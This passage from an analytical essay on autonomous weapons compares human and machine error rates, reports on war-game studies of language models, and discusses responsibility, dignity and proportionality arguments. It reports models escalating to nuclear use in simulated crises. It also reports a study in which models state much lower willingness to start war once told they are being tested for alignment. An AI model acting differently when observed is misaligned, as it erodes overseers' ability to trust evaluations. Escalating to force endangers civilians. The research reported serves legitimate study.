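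He also lists motives for killing civilians, including revenge, punishment and profit, and observes that current artificial intelligence doesn't have them. The commanders who use it still may have them, though. Some soldiers would refuse an order to fire on a village, but a machine would carry it out unless someone had built in a restriction that the commander couldn't remove.

Arkin wants to build such restrictions into the weapon, but he calls his laboratory's work very preliminary and says it is too early to tell whether it will succeed. The unsolved problems he lists include turning the law into rules that a machine can apply and telling combatants from noncombatants. He is more cautious in a 2013 paper quoted by The Fiscal Times, where he writes only that it "may be possible to ultimately create" systems that reduce civilian casualties compared with human soldiers.

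### The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It was the army's fourth such assessment since the start of the Iraq War and the first to cover ethics on the battlefield, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Army medical experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006, as *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) records. Arkin quotes these results:

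| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary | About 10% | About 10% |
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
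| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Well over a third also thought that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants. This supports Arkin's point about emotion.

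Most of these figures describe attitudes, and attitudes don't always lead to actions. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official as saying that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated someone or damaged property, unless she meant only torture. The true figure for mistreatment may be higher, since people have reasons to hide misconduct even in a survey. The figures on reporting a comrade are also ambiguous, because "did not agree" may include people who were undecided.

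The survey counted people, whereas tests of a weapon usually count decisions. About 177 of the 1,767 troops admitted mistreatment. If each of the 1,767 had made 500 decisions about how to treat civilians, and each of the 177 had done wrong once, the error rate would be 0.02% per decision. With ten wrong acts each, it would be 0.2%. These assumptions are invented, but they show why nobody can conclude that software with a 2% false alarm rate is five times better than soldiers. The tasks also differ, since the survey covered blows and broken property, and a weapon that can only fire cannot punch or kick anyone.

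The survey is stronger evidence that armies should treat and train their soldiers better. Misconduct became more frequent as stress increased, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, so shorter tours might reduce it. MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs* reports on a study of an infantry brigade that took an ethics course built partly around clips from popular films. Afterwards, the soldiers said they behaved better towards noncombatants and were more willing to report comrades. These results are self-reported, so the real improvement may be smaller. Still, it would be fairer to compare future machines with future soldiers who have had this training than with the soldiers of 2006, as Arkin does.

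### The USS Vincennes and its airliner

Arkin also discusses the Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort or ignore information that contradicts what they already believe. A crew that expects an attack may read an ambiguous radar track as a diving fighter. He writes that robots need not be vulnerable to this.

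The account by Kahn and her colleagues supports him, since in it the computer was right and the crew was wrong. But whether the ship would have held its fire with the computer in charge would have depended on the rule for firing. A correct identification would have saved the airliner if the rule had been to shoot at any unidentified aircraft within a certain distance, but it might not have if the rule had used only distance and direction.

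Designers can also build something like scenario fulfilment into software. Suppose a program starts with a 99% probability that any aircraft approaching the ship is hostile, or odds of 99 to 1. It then receives a signal that is 20 times as likely to come from an airliner as from a fighter. The odds fall to 99 to 20, which is still a probability of about 83%. The error comes from the starting assumption, not from fear or faulty arithmetic, and the designers may have chosen that assumption because they too expected an attack.

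The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were nearly the reverse, because the machines made the false identification. One side of the debate can cite the Vincennes and the other the Patriot, but neither case establishes how often people or machines make mistakes. Estimating those rates would also require counting the occasions when nothing happened, such as when crews correctly left an airliner alone.

### Human failings and laboratory scores

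Evidence that soldiers do badly does not prove that machines would do better. *…And we are here as on a darkling plain* compares research findings on soldiers' conduct with roboticists' claims about their machines. This is probably the only comparison that the evidence allowed, but it compares what people did with a forecast of what machines would do. Arkin's case has the same weakness, since he has wartime figures for soldiers but not for his robots.

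Laboratory scores are only a partial guide to how machines and people compare in battle. Software that recognises 98% of military vehicles in clear photographs may do much worse in battle, but people also get worse there because they are tired and frightened. The comparison therefore depends on how far each one's accuracy falls. Suppose the software drops from 98% to 80%, while trained observers drop from 95% to 85%. The software would then be more accurate than the observers in the laboratory but less accurate in battle. A tester who compared the software's laboratory score with the observers' battle score would find the software ahead by 98% to 85%, but this would not show which to use.

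### War games with experts and language models

War games avoid some of these problems because people and machines can receive the same briefing and list of options. Most of the recent experiments use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gathered 214 national security experts in 48 teams for *Human vs. Machine*, the best-known early experiment. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. They first set rules for firing and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. After learning that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among a Chinese maritime militia, they chose a response. Three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game by simulating a whole team's discussion and choices.

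GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than people to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other. The results did not change significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or every player as an aggressive sociopath, although real teams of such people would surely have behaved differently.

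Agreement with experts is a poor measure of the quality of a model's decisions. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, agreed with the experts most, and it was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. The experts were not an ideal standard either. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the new weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and this had no statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but one would expect a weapon's accuracy to matter a great deal to anyone setting rules for its use.

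*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulated crises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This was hardly better than chance, since each decision had three to six options and random choices would have matched the students' between 17% and 33% of the time.

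Agreeing with the students only a third of the time doesn't make the best models wrong, or even unusual. The study seems to have had only one group of students for each decision, so it can't establish how often two groups would have agreed. If two groups would also have agreed only a third of the time, the best models agreed with the students as often as another group would have.

### Simulated nuclear crises

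In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. Each turn, both models publicly signalled an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

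All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini deliberately chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

These results are alarming, but the game's rules may explain some of them. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a player who made concessions would usually lose ground. The study had no human players, so there is no way to tell whether people would also have escalated under these rules. Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But real leaders know that people will die, so this comparison does not meet the condition that humans and machines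 perform the same task.

Payne's finding about deadlines is more useful, because it compares the same model with and without one. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't completely separate the effects of the two. But anyone who had tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

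Models look far more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, asking each question five times. On questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though some threatened it in more than 20%. Part of the contrast with Payne comes from counting whole games rather than single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 48% of such games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³²). The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, rules and scenarios.

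The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct answers or human answers for comparison. Human experts might be just as inconsistent if they answered the same question five times without remembering the earlier times.

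Models can also react to being tested, much as human officers probably behave better when they know someone is watching. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and every model's score dropped. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 of them with it. Few testers tell a model so openly that it is being tested, but one who did would have good reason to doubt that the result applied to real use.

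### What the games reveal about weapons

War games can show how consistent a model's choices are, how easily a change of wording alters them, and whether the model chooses force more often than people do in the same game. This matters if commanders take advice from the model, because advice that switches from a nuclear threat to negotiations when the facts are the same is of little use.

The games are much weaker evidence about weapons that select and attack targets. Players in a game receive the facts in words, but a Harpy or a drone has to establish them from sensor data, and most of the errors discussed so far happen at that point. A model could have excellent judgement about whether to attack a convoy and still be unable to tell a military convoy from an aid convoy. The computer on a ship-defence gun may also identify missiles very well even though it cannot answer any question about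 nuclear policy. In addition, the games mostly lack correct answers, so they measure disagreement rather than error.

Two other studies suggest ways to make the comparison more useful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* measures how often language models target civilians and how well they follow the law's targeting rules, which is closer to decisions about individual attacks. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models with what people did in real territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This avoids relying on human players who know that nobody will die, but the people in those disputes had different information and more time than the models. For weapons, the most informative experiment would give trained crews and the weapon's software the same sensor recordings from real operations in which the true identity of each object was established afterwards.

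### A hundred crews and a hundred machines

Even if such an experiment found that people and machines had the same average error rate, their errors could be distributed very differently. Suppose one hundred crews each carry out one attack, and each crew has an independent 4% chance of hitting the wrong target. Suppose also that one hundred machines run identical software, with a 4% chance of a fault that makes all of them hit the wrong target. Without the fault, none of them do. Both groups make four errors on average.

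| | 100 independent crews | 100 machines with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of no errors | 1.7% | 96% |
| Chance of more than eight errors | 1.9% | 4% |
| Chance of 100 errors | Practically zero | 4% |

The machines will most likely make no mistakes, but there is a small chance that they will cause a disaster that the crews would almost never cause. A commander who has used the machines successfully several times may conclude that they are much better than the crews. If harm grows in proportion to the number of errors, the two groups are equally good, but it often grows faster. Four wrong strikes in a day might lead to apologies and an inquiry, while a hundred might overwhelm every hospital in the area or start a wider war.

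Real cases lie between these extremes. If any two attackers' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)),

where n is the number of attackers and p is the chance that each one errs. The standard deviation measures how far the number typically is from the average. For the independent crews it is about 2, and for the machines with a shared fault it is nearly 20. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is already about 6.5, so a weak connection between errors can matter a lot when there are many attackers.

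Human errors have common causes too. Bad intelligence can mislead every crew that receives it. Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists, such as unclear orders, poor training and derogatory names for the enemy, can affect a whole unit. In the 2006 survey, a third of the marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. Machines, meanwhile, rarely behave as perfect copies of each other. Identical drones see different scenes, and a fault that appears only in fog won't affect those in sunshine. Individual language models tested by Jensen and colleagues often gave inconsistent answers.

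An army can reduce the danger by using software from several developers, as long as the programs don't all fail in the same situations. Programs trained on similar data may well do so. Solopova and colleagues found that agreement among models from six companies was higher than agreement among the models and students together. The difference was small, but it is a reason to check whether rival products fail independently.

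Launching in stages can prevent more errors. Suppose the hundred machines attack in groups of ten, and people check the results of each group before they launch the next. If the software has the fault, ten machines hit the wrong targets and the other ninety stay on the ground. The average falls from four errors to 0.4. The crews gain much less from the same procedure, because one crew's mistake is no evidence that the next crew will make one. Staging the machines' attack works only if people can find out what the first ten hit before they launch the rest, which is difficult when each weapon destroys itself and its camera in the attack.

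## Deciding whether a machine can replace human judgement

Many philosophers and lawyers would object to letting a weapon select targets even if good trials found that it hit the wrong target no more often than trained crews do, and that its mistakes didn't all come at once. Oimann, in a survey of the debate, accepts that there is arguably no legal obstacle to using such weapons once they meet the standards of humanitarian law. The problem of who is morally responsible for their mistakes would remain. Other critics object that a machine kills without the right reasons, or without regard for the person it kills. The legal position is also uncertain, because proportionality may require a human to assess each attack.

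### Sparrow's responsibility argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft had reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but a human pilot who acted on them would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead, and argues as follows:

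1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because a machine that learns can make choices they neither intended nor expected.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence such a machine but do not determine what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
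5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. He argues that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone answering for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also expects wars to become worse if nobody can tell whom to prosecute. On the fourth premise, he accepts that a future machine might suffer in a way that people took seriously. But that machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

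An army could declare the commander responsible. Sparrow thinks this moves the injustice from the victims to the commander, who may go to prison for something they could not control.

The second and third premises depend on two conditions. Sparrow writes that programmers cannot answer for outcomes "that they could neither control nor predict", and both conditions must hold to remove responsibility. An artillery officer can't steer a shell after firing it, but knows that some shells miss, and Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible when one does. An operator may not expect the aircraft to turn towards the surrendering soldiers, but is responsible for not pressing the abort button if it works and there is enough time to press it.

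Sparrow might reply that a lack of control is enough to leave nobody responsible, because he thinks child soldiers pose the same problem. A child sent to kill someone might be more reliable than a bomb, yet the commander doesn't control the child and the child is too young to blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, find this unconvincing. They hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, fully responsible for the killings those children carried out. But they think nobody was fully responsible when two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. Neither Kony nor the parents controlled the children when they killed, but Kony had armed his child soldiers and knew what would follow.

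Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. A commander who knows that a weapon is barely tested and launches it over a town anyway is responsible for taking that risk. Nobody is responsible for a harm only if the people involved had no control over it, didn't foresee it, and had good reason to expect nothing like it.

| Case | Could anyone control the outcome after launch? | Could anyone foresee the risk? | Who is responsible? |
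|---|---|---|---|
| A shell lands on a house near its target | No | Yes | The officer who ordered the shelling |
| A Harpy hits a mobile radar that the enemy has parked beside a hospital | No | Yes, if such radars often move near hospitals | Whoever set the search area and the time |
| An operator watches a drone dive at the wrong lorry and does nothing | Yes | Perhaps not | The operator, if there was time to react |
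| A crew launches a barely tested weapon over a town | No | They knew that they couldn't predict it | The crew, and whoever issued the weapon |
| A well-tested weapon changes its own target criteria in flight and attacks people who are surrendering | No | Not if years of trials gave no hint of it | Possibly nobody |

Even the last case is doubtful, since someone decided to field a weapon that could rewrite its own target criteria and could have foreseen that it might do so badly. In his 2023 taxonomy of responsibility gaps, Nathan Wood likewise treats them as a problem for only some types of autonomous weapon. Replying to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, Wood (2024) adds that in almost all cases at least one person will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it.

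Johannes Himmelreich disputes the third premise in a 2019 article on killer robots. He argues that commanders do control whether these weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible simply because they are in command. Military law already contains a version of this idea. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew of them, or had information from which they should have known, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. This rule also depends on foresight and control, but it was made for subordinates who can stand trial. A court that acquits a commander over a massacre can still convict the soldier who carried it out, but if a machine did the killing, nobody is left to convict.

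*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) develops a political conception of responsibility for wars, in which a group can bear responsibility for what its machines do. A state can compensate the victims' families and explain what happened. That would give the families part of what Sparrow thinks they deserve, but it would do less to deter other officers from being careless.

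### Simpson and Müller on tolerable failures

Simpson and Müller also reject the first premise, because people accept other technology that sometimes kills without anyone being to blame. Their example is a bridge, which engineers build to a "tolerance level", meaning how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its value and the people it puts at risk. If the bridge collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough to survive could do more good elsewhere.

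For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level would include how reliably it must attack only combatants. Public authorities would have to set and enforce this standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions the standard covers. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty and the weapon still killed a civilian, the death would be a tragedy, but no one would be to blame for it.

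Simpson and Müller separate blame from responsibility. A company that sells a malaria drug with a rare but serious side effect, such as hallucinations, is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug is valuable overall. Whether the drug is acceptable depends on how many patients have hallucinations, so one patient's case can't settle it. Similarly, an inquiry into a single wrong strike could establish that everyone followed the rules, but someone would have to collect the results of many strikes to judge whether the weapon was reliable enough.

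They set two conditions for using such weapons. The weapons must expose the other side's civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They do not think counting total deaths is enough, because they accept the philosopher James Lenman's principle that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected. They illustrate this principle with a population of 20 million.

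| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to G. The army that uses them removes its own soldiers from danger and puts the other country's civilians at less risk than human soldiers would.

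This comparison treats all the civilians as one group, but a weapon may reduce the risk for some and raise it for others. Suppose that 10,000 civilians each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed by human crews, so the expected number of deaths is ten. An autonomous weapon cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 for the 9,000 who live in town. But it mistakes tractors for tanks, so the risk for the other 1,000, who are farmers, rises to 1 in 200. Expected deaths fall from ten to about six, yet the farmers are in the position of the unlucky million under policy F. By Lenman's principle, the army would have to protect the farmers as well, for example by keeping the weapon away from fields during the day.

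The first condition also concerns the total risk from an army's operations, so the error rate per attack isn't enough to determine whether a weapon meets it. If the weapon errs in 3% of attacks and crews err in 4%, but the army makes 200 attacks with the weapon instead of the 100 that crews would have made, wrong strikes rise from four to six.

Simpson and Müller deal less well with a machine like Sparrow's, which has its own reasons for killing prisoners. They compare arming a nearly autonomous robot to handing car keys to a learner, where the person who hands over the keys is negligent. The comparison works only until the learner passes a driving test, because responsibility for bad driving then moves to the driver. When a robot passes its test, there is no driver to take responsibility. Calling the massacre of prisoners a tolerable failure, like a flood, is plausible only if nobody decided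 on it, which depends on whether the robot made a decision.

### Whether machines decide

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) repeats the view, which he shares with Lundgren and Rebera, that machines execute processes and do not make decisions. Sparrow also sets a demanding standard for a real decision. On his account, an agent acts autonomously if its actions originate in it and reflect ends it has in some sense chosen. He doesn't claim that existing weapons meet this standard, but he thinks future ones could fall into a grey area between tools and persons.

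Human brains also run on physical processes, so describing what a weapon does as "processes" isn't enough to show that it doesn't decide. A better reason to deny that current weapons decide is that they cannot revise their goals. A Harpy, for example, can't call off its attack because it has concluded that the war is unjust. Simpson and Müller conjecture that the important boundary lies roughly here, between machines with goals fixed by their programmers and machines that can choose their own.

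If Wood is right, there is no second decision-maker to take responsibility away from the commander, and Sparrow's third premise fails for current weapons. The responsibility gap could still arise from unpredictability. As Simpson and Müller explain, the philosopher Andreas Matthias traced the gap in 2004 to machines that adapt to their surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what they will do. His argument doesn't require the machine to decide anything. Nobody chooses the number a roulette wheel lands on, but whoever chooses to spin it has to answer for the bet.

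Whether people have made the relevant decision depends on what they leave open for the machine to select. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) allows machines to carry out moral decisions that people have made beforehand, but not to influence the outcome of a moral decision by themselves. Suppose a Harpy could attack any of three radars in an empty desert. Which one it selects makes no moral difference, so the crew made the moral decision when they launched it. If one of the radars is beside a clinic, the selection matters a great deal. Unless the crew considered that radar in advance and accepted the danger to the clinic, nobody made that judgement, even if the machine's selection is called a process.

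### Rules, judgement and reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two further objections in 2015. Both are objections in principle, though they count as reasons against using autonomous weapons that stronger reasons could outweigh. Michael Robillard, who summarises the two objections in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both and denies that these weapons are morally problematic in principle. The first can be set out in three steps:

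1. Nobody can reduce good moral judgement to a set of rules.
2. A machine can only follow rules.
3. A machine therefore cannot judge as a good person would.

Wood and Rebera defend the first premise with an account of practical judgement that goes back to Aristotle. A person with good judgement, in this account, sees what a situation calls for, often without applying a rule, and knows when a rule has an exception. Their example is the "naked soldier", an enemy whom a soldier catches bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law permits the attack, but many soldiers have hesitated. Software could correctly identify the bather as a combatant but miss what made those soldiers hesitate. People can also notice something important when they aren't looking for it, whereas designers can't train a weapon on every fact that might matter.

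This affects what it means for a machine to err no more often than a person. In a test that counts only wrongly identified targets, the attack on the bather would be a success. The machine could match the crew's score and still attack people the crew would have spared. Someone who thinks soldiers have no duty to spare the bather won't count this as a loss, but the tester has to decide whether it is one before comparing the scores.

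The second premise is weaker. Software that learns from examples can recognise a face that nobody could describe precisely, because it doesn't need anyone to write down the rules. It might learn to imitate good officers in the same way. Wood and Rebera argue that if people could codify these abilities, someone would probably have programmed them already, but this shows very little about software that learns. A better reply is that an imitation is only as good as its examples. Officers rarely meet the same moral problem hundreds of times, and they often disagree about what they should have done.

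Wood and Rebera accept that armies can sometimes use such machines, but they want the judgement to come earlier, in the decision to deploy. They describe judgement as a resource that tiredness and stress use up. In their example, a commander can deal with the present threats herself but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If that happens, she might let a machine intercept incoming missiles and drones to save her attention for harder decisions. In their view, the machine takes over only the function, and the responsibility stays with people, although it may move from one person to another.

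That seems a sensible way to divide the work, because incoming missiles raise few questions that need a person's judgement. Wood and Rebera's test for correct delegation is less sensible. They say a commander who has handed over tasks should finish the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since otherwise she delegated too much. But she would then have little left if the enemy attacked that evening. She may also misjudge how much she has left, since tired people can be overconfident, as in the experiment on searching for undersea threats.

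The second objection from Purves and his colleagues is about motives:

1. Someone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. Something is therefore wrong when a machine kills, even if it kills the right person.

The first premise is somewhat persuasive. Few people would want an army to recruit a man who longs to kill members of an ethnic group, even if he promised to shoot only lawful targets and kept his promise. But much of the worry about him is that his hatred might later lead him to break that promise, which doesn't apply to a machine because it has no hatred.

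The usual reply is that the relevant reasons are those of the person who uses the weapon. Nobody objects to a bullet for having no reasons of its own. Wood objects to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, arguing that a weapon, like a thermostat, can extend its user's will without responding to moral reasons itself. If he sets his office thermostat to a temperature that makes a sick visitor worse, the thermostat is still under his control, and he is at fault for forgetting about the visitor. He adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to respond to reasons.

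The reply works only for targets that the user's reasons cover. An officer who launches a Harpy because enemy air-defence radars threaten her aircraft has a reason that applies to any such radar in the area, including one she has never seen. Suppose she instead sends a drone to attack armed men in a street because they are firing at her troops, and one of them drops his rifle and raises his hands before it arrives. Her reason no longer applies to him, but if the drone can't detect the change, it kills him anyway. Designers could prevent some of these cases by making the weapon check for raised hands or a dropped rifle. In the remaining cases, she should use it only where she can expect her reason to hold until the strike.

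### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected that death by algorithm violates human dignity. The argument is roughly this:

1. Killing someone is compatible with their dignity only if a human being has considered whether that person should die.
2. When a weapon selects a person by itself, no human being has done so.
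3. The killing therefore violates the person's dignity, even if the law permits it and the weapon makes no mistake.

One objection is that killing with older weapons shows no more regard for the victims. Gunners who shell a trench don't know who is in it, and a mine can't take account of who steps on it. Leveringhaus surveys the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency and finds that some do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones. He still regards autonomous weapons as problematic at present because they are not predictable enough.

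The example of mines could count against mines instead of the dignity argument. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. Shells are a harder case for defenders of the dignity argument. The gunners haven't considered each soldier in the trench, but they have judged the group to be a threat at about the time of the attack. If judging the group is enough, an army could also meet that standard with a machine confined to the same trench for a few minutes. It would not meet it with a machine that searches a town for six hours and attacks people its users never considered, even as a group.

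If defenders insist that someone must consider each individual, they must also condemn most artillery and bombing, along with some killings that people approve one by one. An officer who spends a few seconds on a name from a computer's list hardly considers whether that person should die. Human attention also doesn't always amount to respect, since a sniper may study a victim for an hour and despise him. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) warns that autonomous weapons can be horrifying precisely when people control them and they do what their operators intended.

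Acting on the dignity objection would also lead to more civilian deaths if machines are more accurate. Suppose crews would kill ten civilians in a battle and an autonomous weapon would kill five. If the weapon were rejected for the sake of dignity, five more civilians would die, and it is hard to believe that the civilians would accept this. When both would kill the same number, choosing the crew causes no extra deaths, so dignity is a reasonable ground for preferring it. The objection applies only to weapons that target people, because objects such as missiles and radars have no dignity. Attacking a radar may still kill its operators, however.

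In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argued that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in specific circumstances. This fits his earlier view that existing weapons, whatever their makers call them, raise no special problem of responsibility.

### Judging proportionality in advance

Many share Sari's view that current machines can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a person has to do it. They disagree about whether that person must assess each strike or may assess a set of strikes before launching the weapon.

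The case for advance assessment starts with the legal meaning of "attack". Wood, citing the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, notes that an attack in law can be a concerted effort larger than a single strike. If so, one assessment can cover several strikes. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration, but can't tell them from heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks are still in the fields but farmers are very unlikely to be. A careful commander could judge the whole night's strikes together because the same facts would hold for all of them.

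Defining an attack too broadly is dangerous. If one assessment covers fifty strikes across a province, a commander could excuse a terrible result in one village by pointing to a great advantage elsewhere. The Protocol limits this risk for bombardment by forbidding attackers to treat clearly separate targets in a town as a single target.

Facts can also change after the launch. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher hidden in a valley, and the munition may take three hours to find it. If the valley stays as it is, she expects the strike to kill 0.5 civilians on average. Displaced families may arrive and camp there before the strike, in which case she would expect six deaths. The law sets no exchange rate between lives and rocket launchers, but assume that more than three deaths would be excessive. If q is the chance that the families arrive, the expected number of deaths at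 launch is

0.5 × (1 − q) + 6 × q.

She might instead use a munition she can watch and recall. Suppose that if the families arrive, she notices them and stops the attack in time four times out of five.

| Chance that families arrive | Expected deaths without recall | Expected deaths with recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.1 |

If there is a 2% chance that the families will arrive, she can lawfully launch either munition, assuming that the launcher is a lawful target and she has taken the other precautions. If they do arrive and die, her original judgement was still lawful, because its lawfulness depends on what she could reasonably expect when she made it. If the chance is 50%, launching the munition that she can't recall is disproportionate from the start, but launching the other is not, because she can correct her judgement later. She shouldn't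 rely only on the average, though, because an even chance of killing six people ought to worry her more than 3.3 suggests, and she should first try to find out where the families are going.

Suppose she launches the munition with recall and sees the families arrive in the second hour. Her earlier assessment no longer justifies the strike, and the duty of precaution requires her to call it off. If she had launched the other munition, she would see the same families but be unable to stop the strike, so failing to cancel it would not break the rule on cancelling. But the Protocol also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If both munitions were available and would have worked equally well against the launcher, she should have chosen the one she could stop.

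The military advantage can change as well. By the third hour, the launcher may have fired its last rocket, or its crew may have abandoned it. The strike would then gain much less than the commander expected, so even 0.5 deaths could be too many. A weapon or a commander watching only for civilians would miss this change.

An advance assessment can therefore replace a later one only while the facts it relies on are likely to remain true. In a valley near a road full of displaced families, those facts may change within twenty minutes, so the commander needs a shorter search or a way to check again before the strike.
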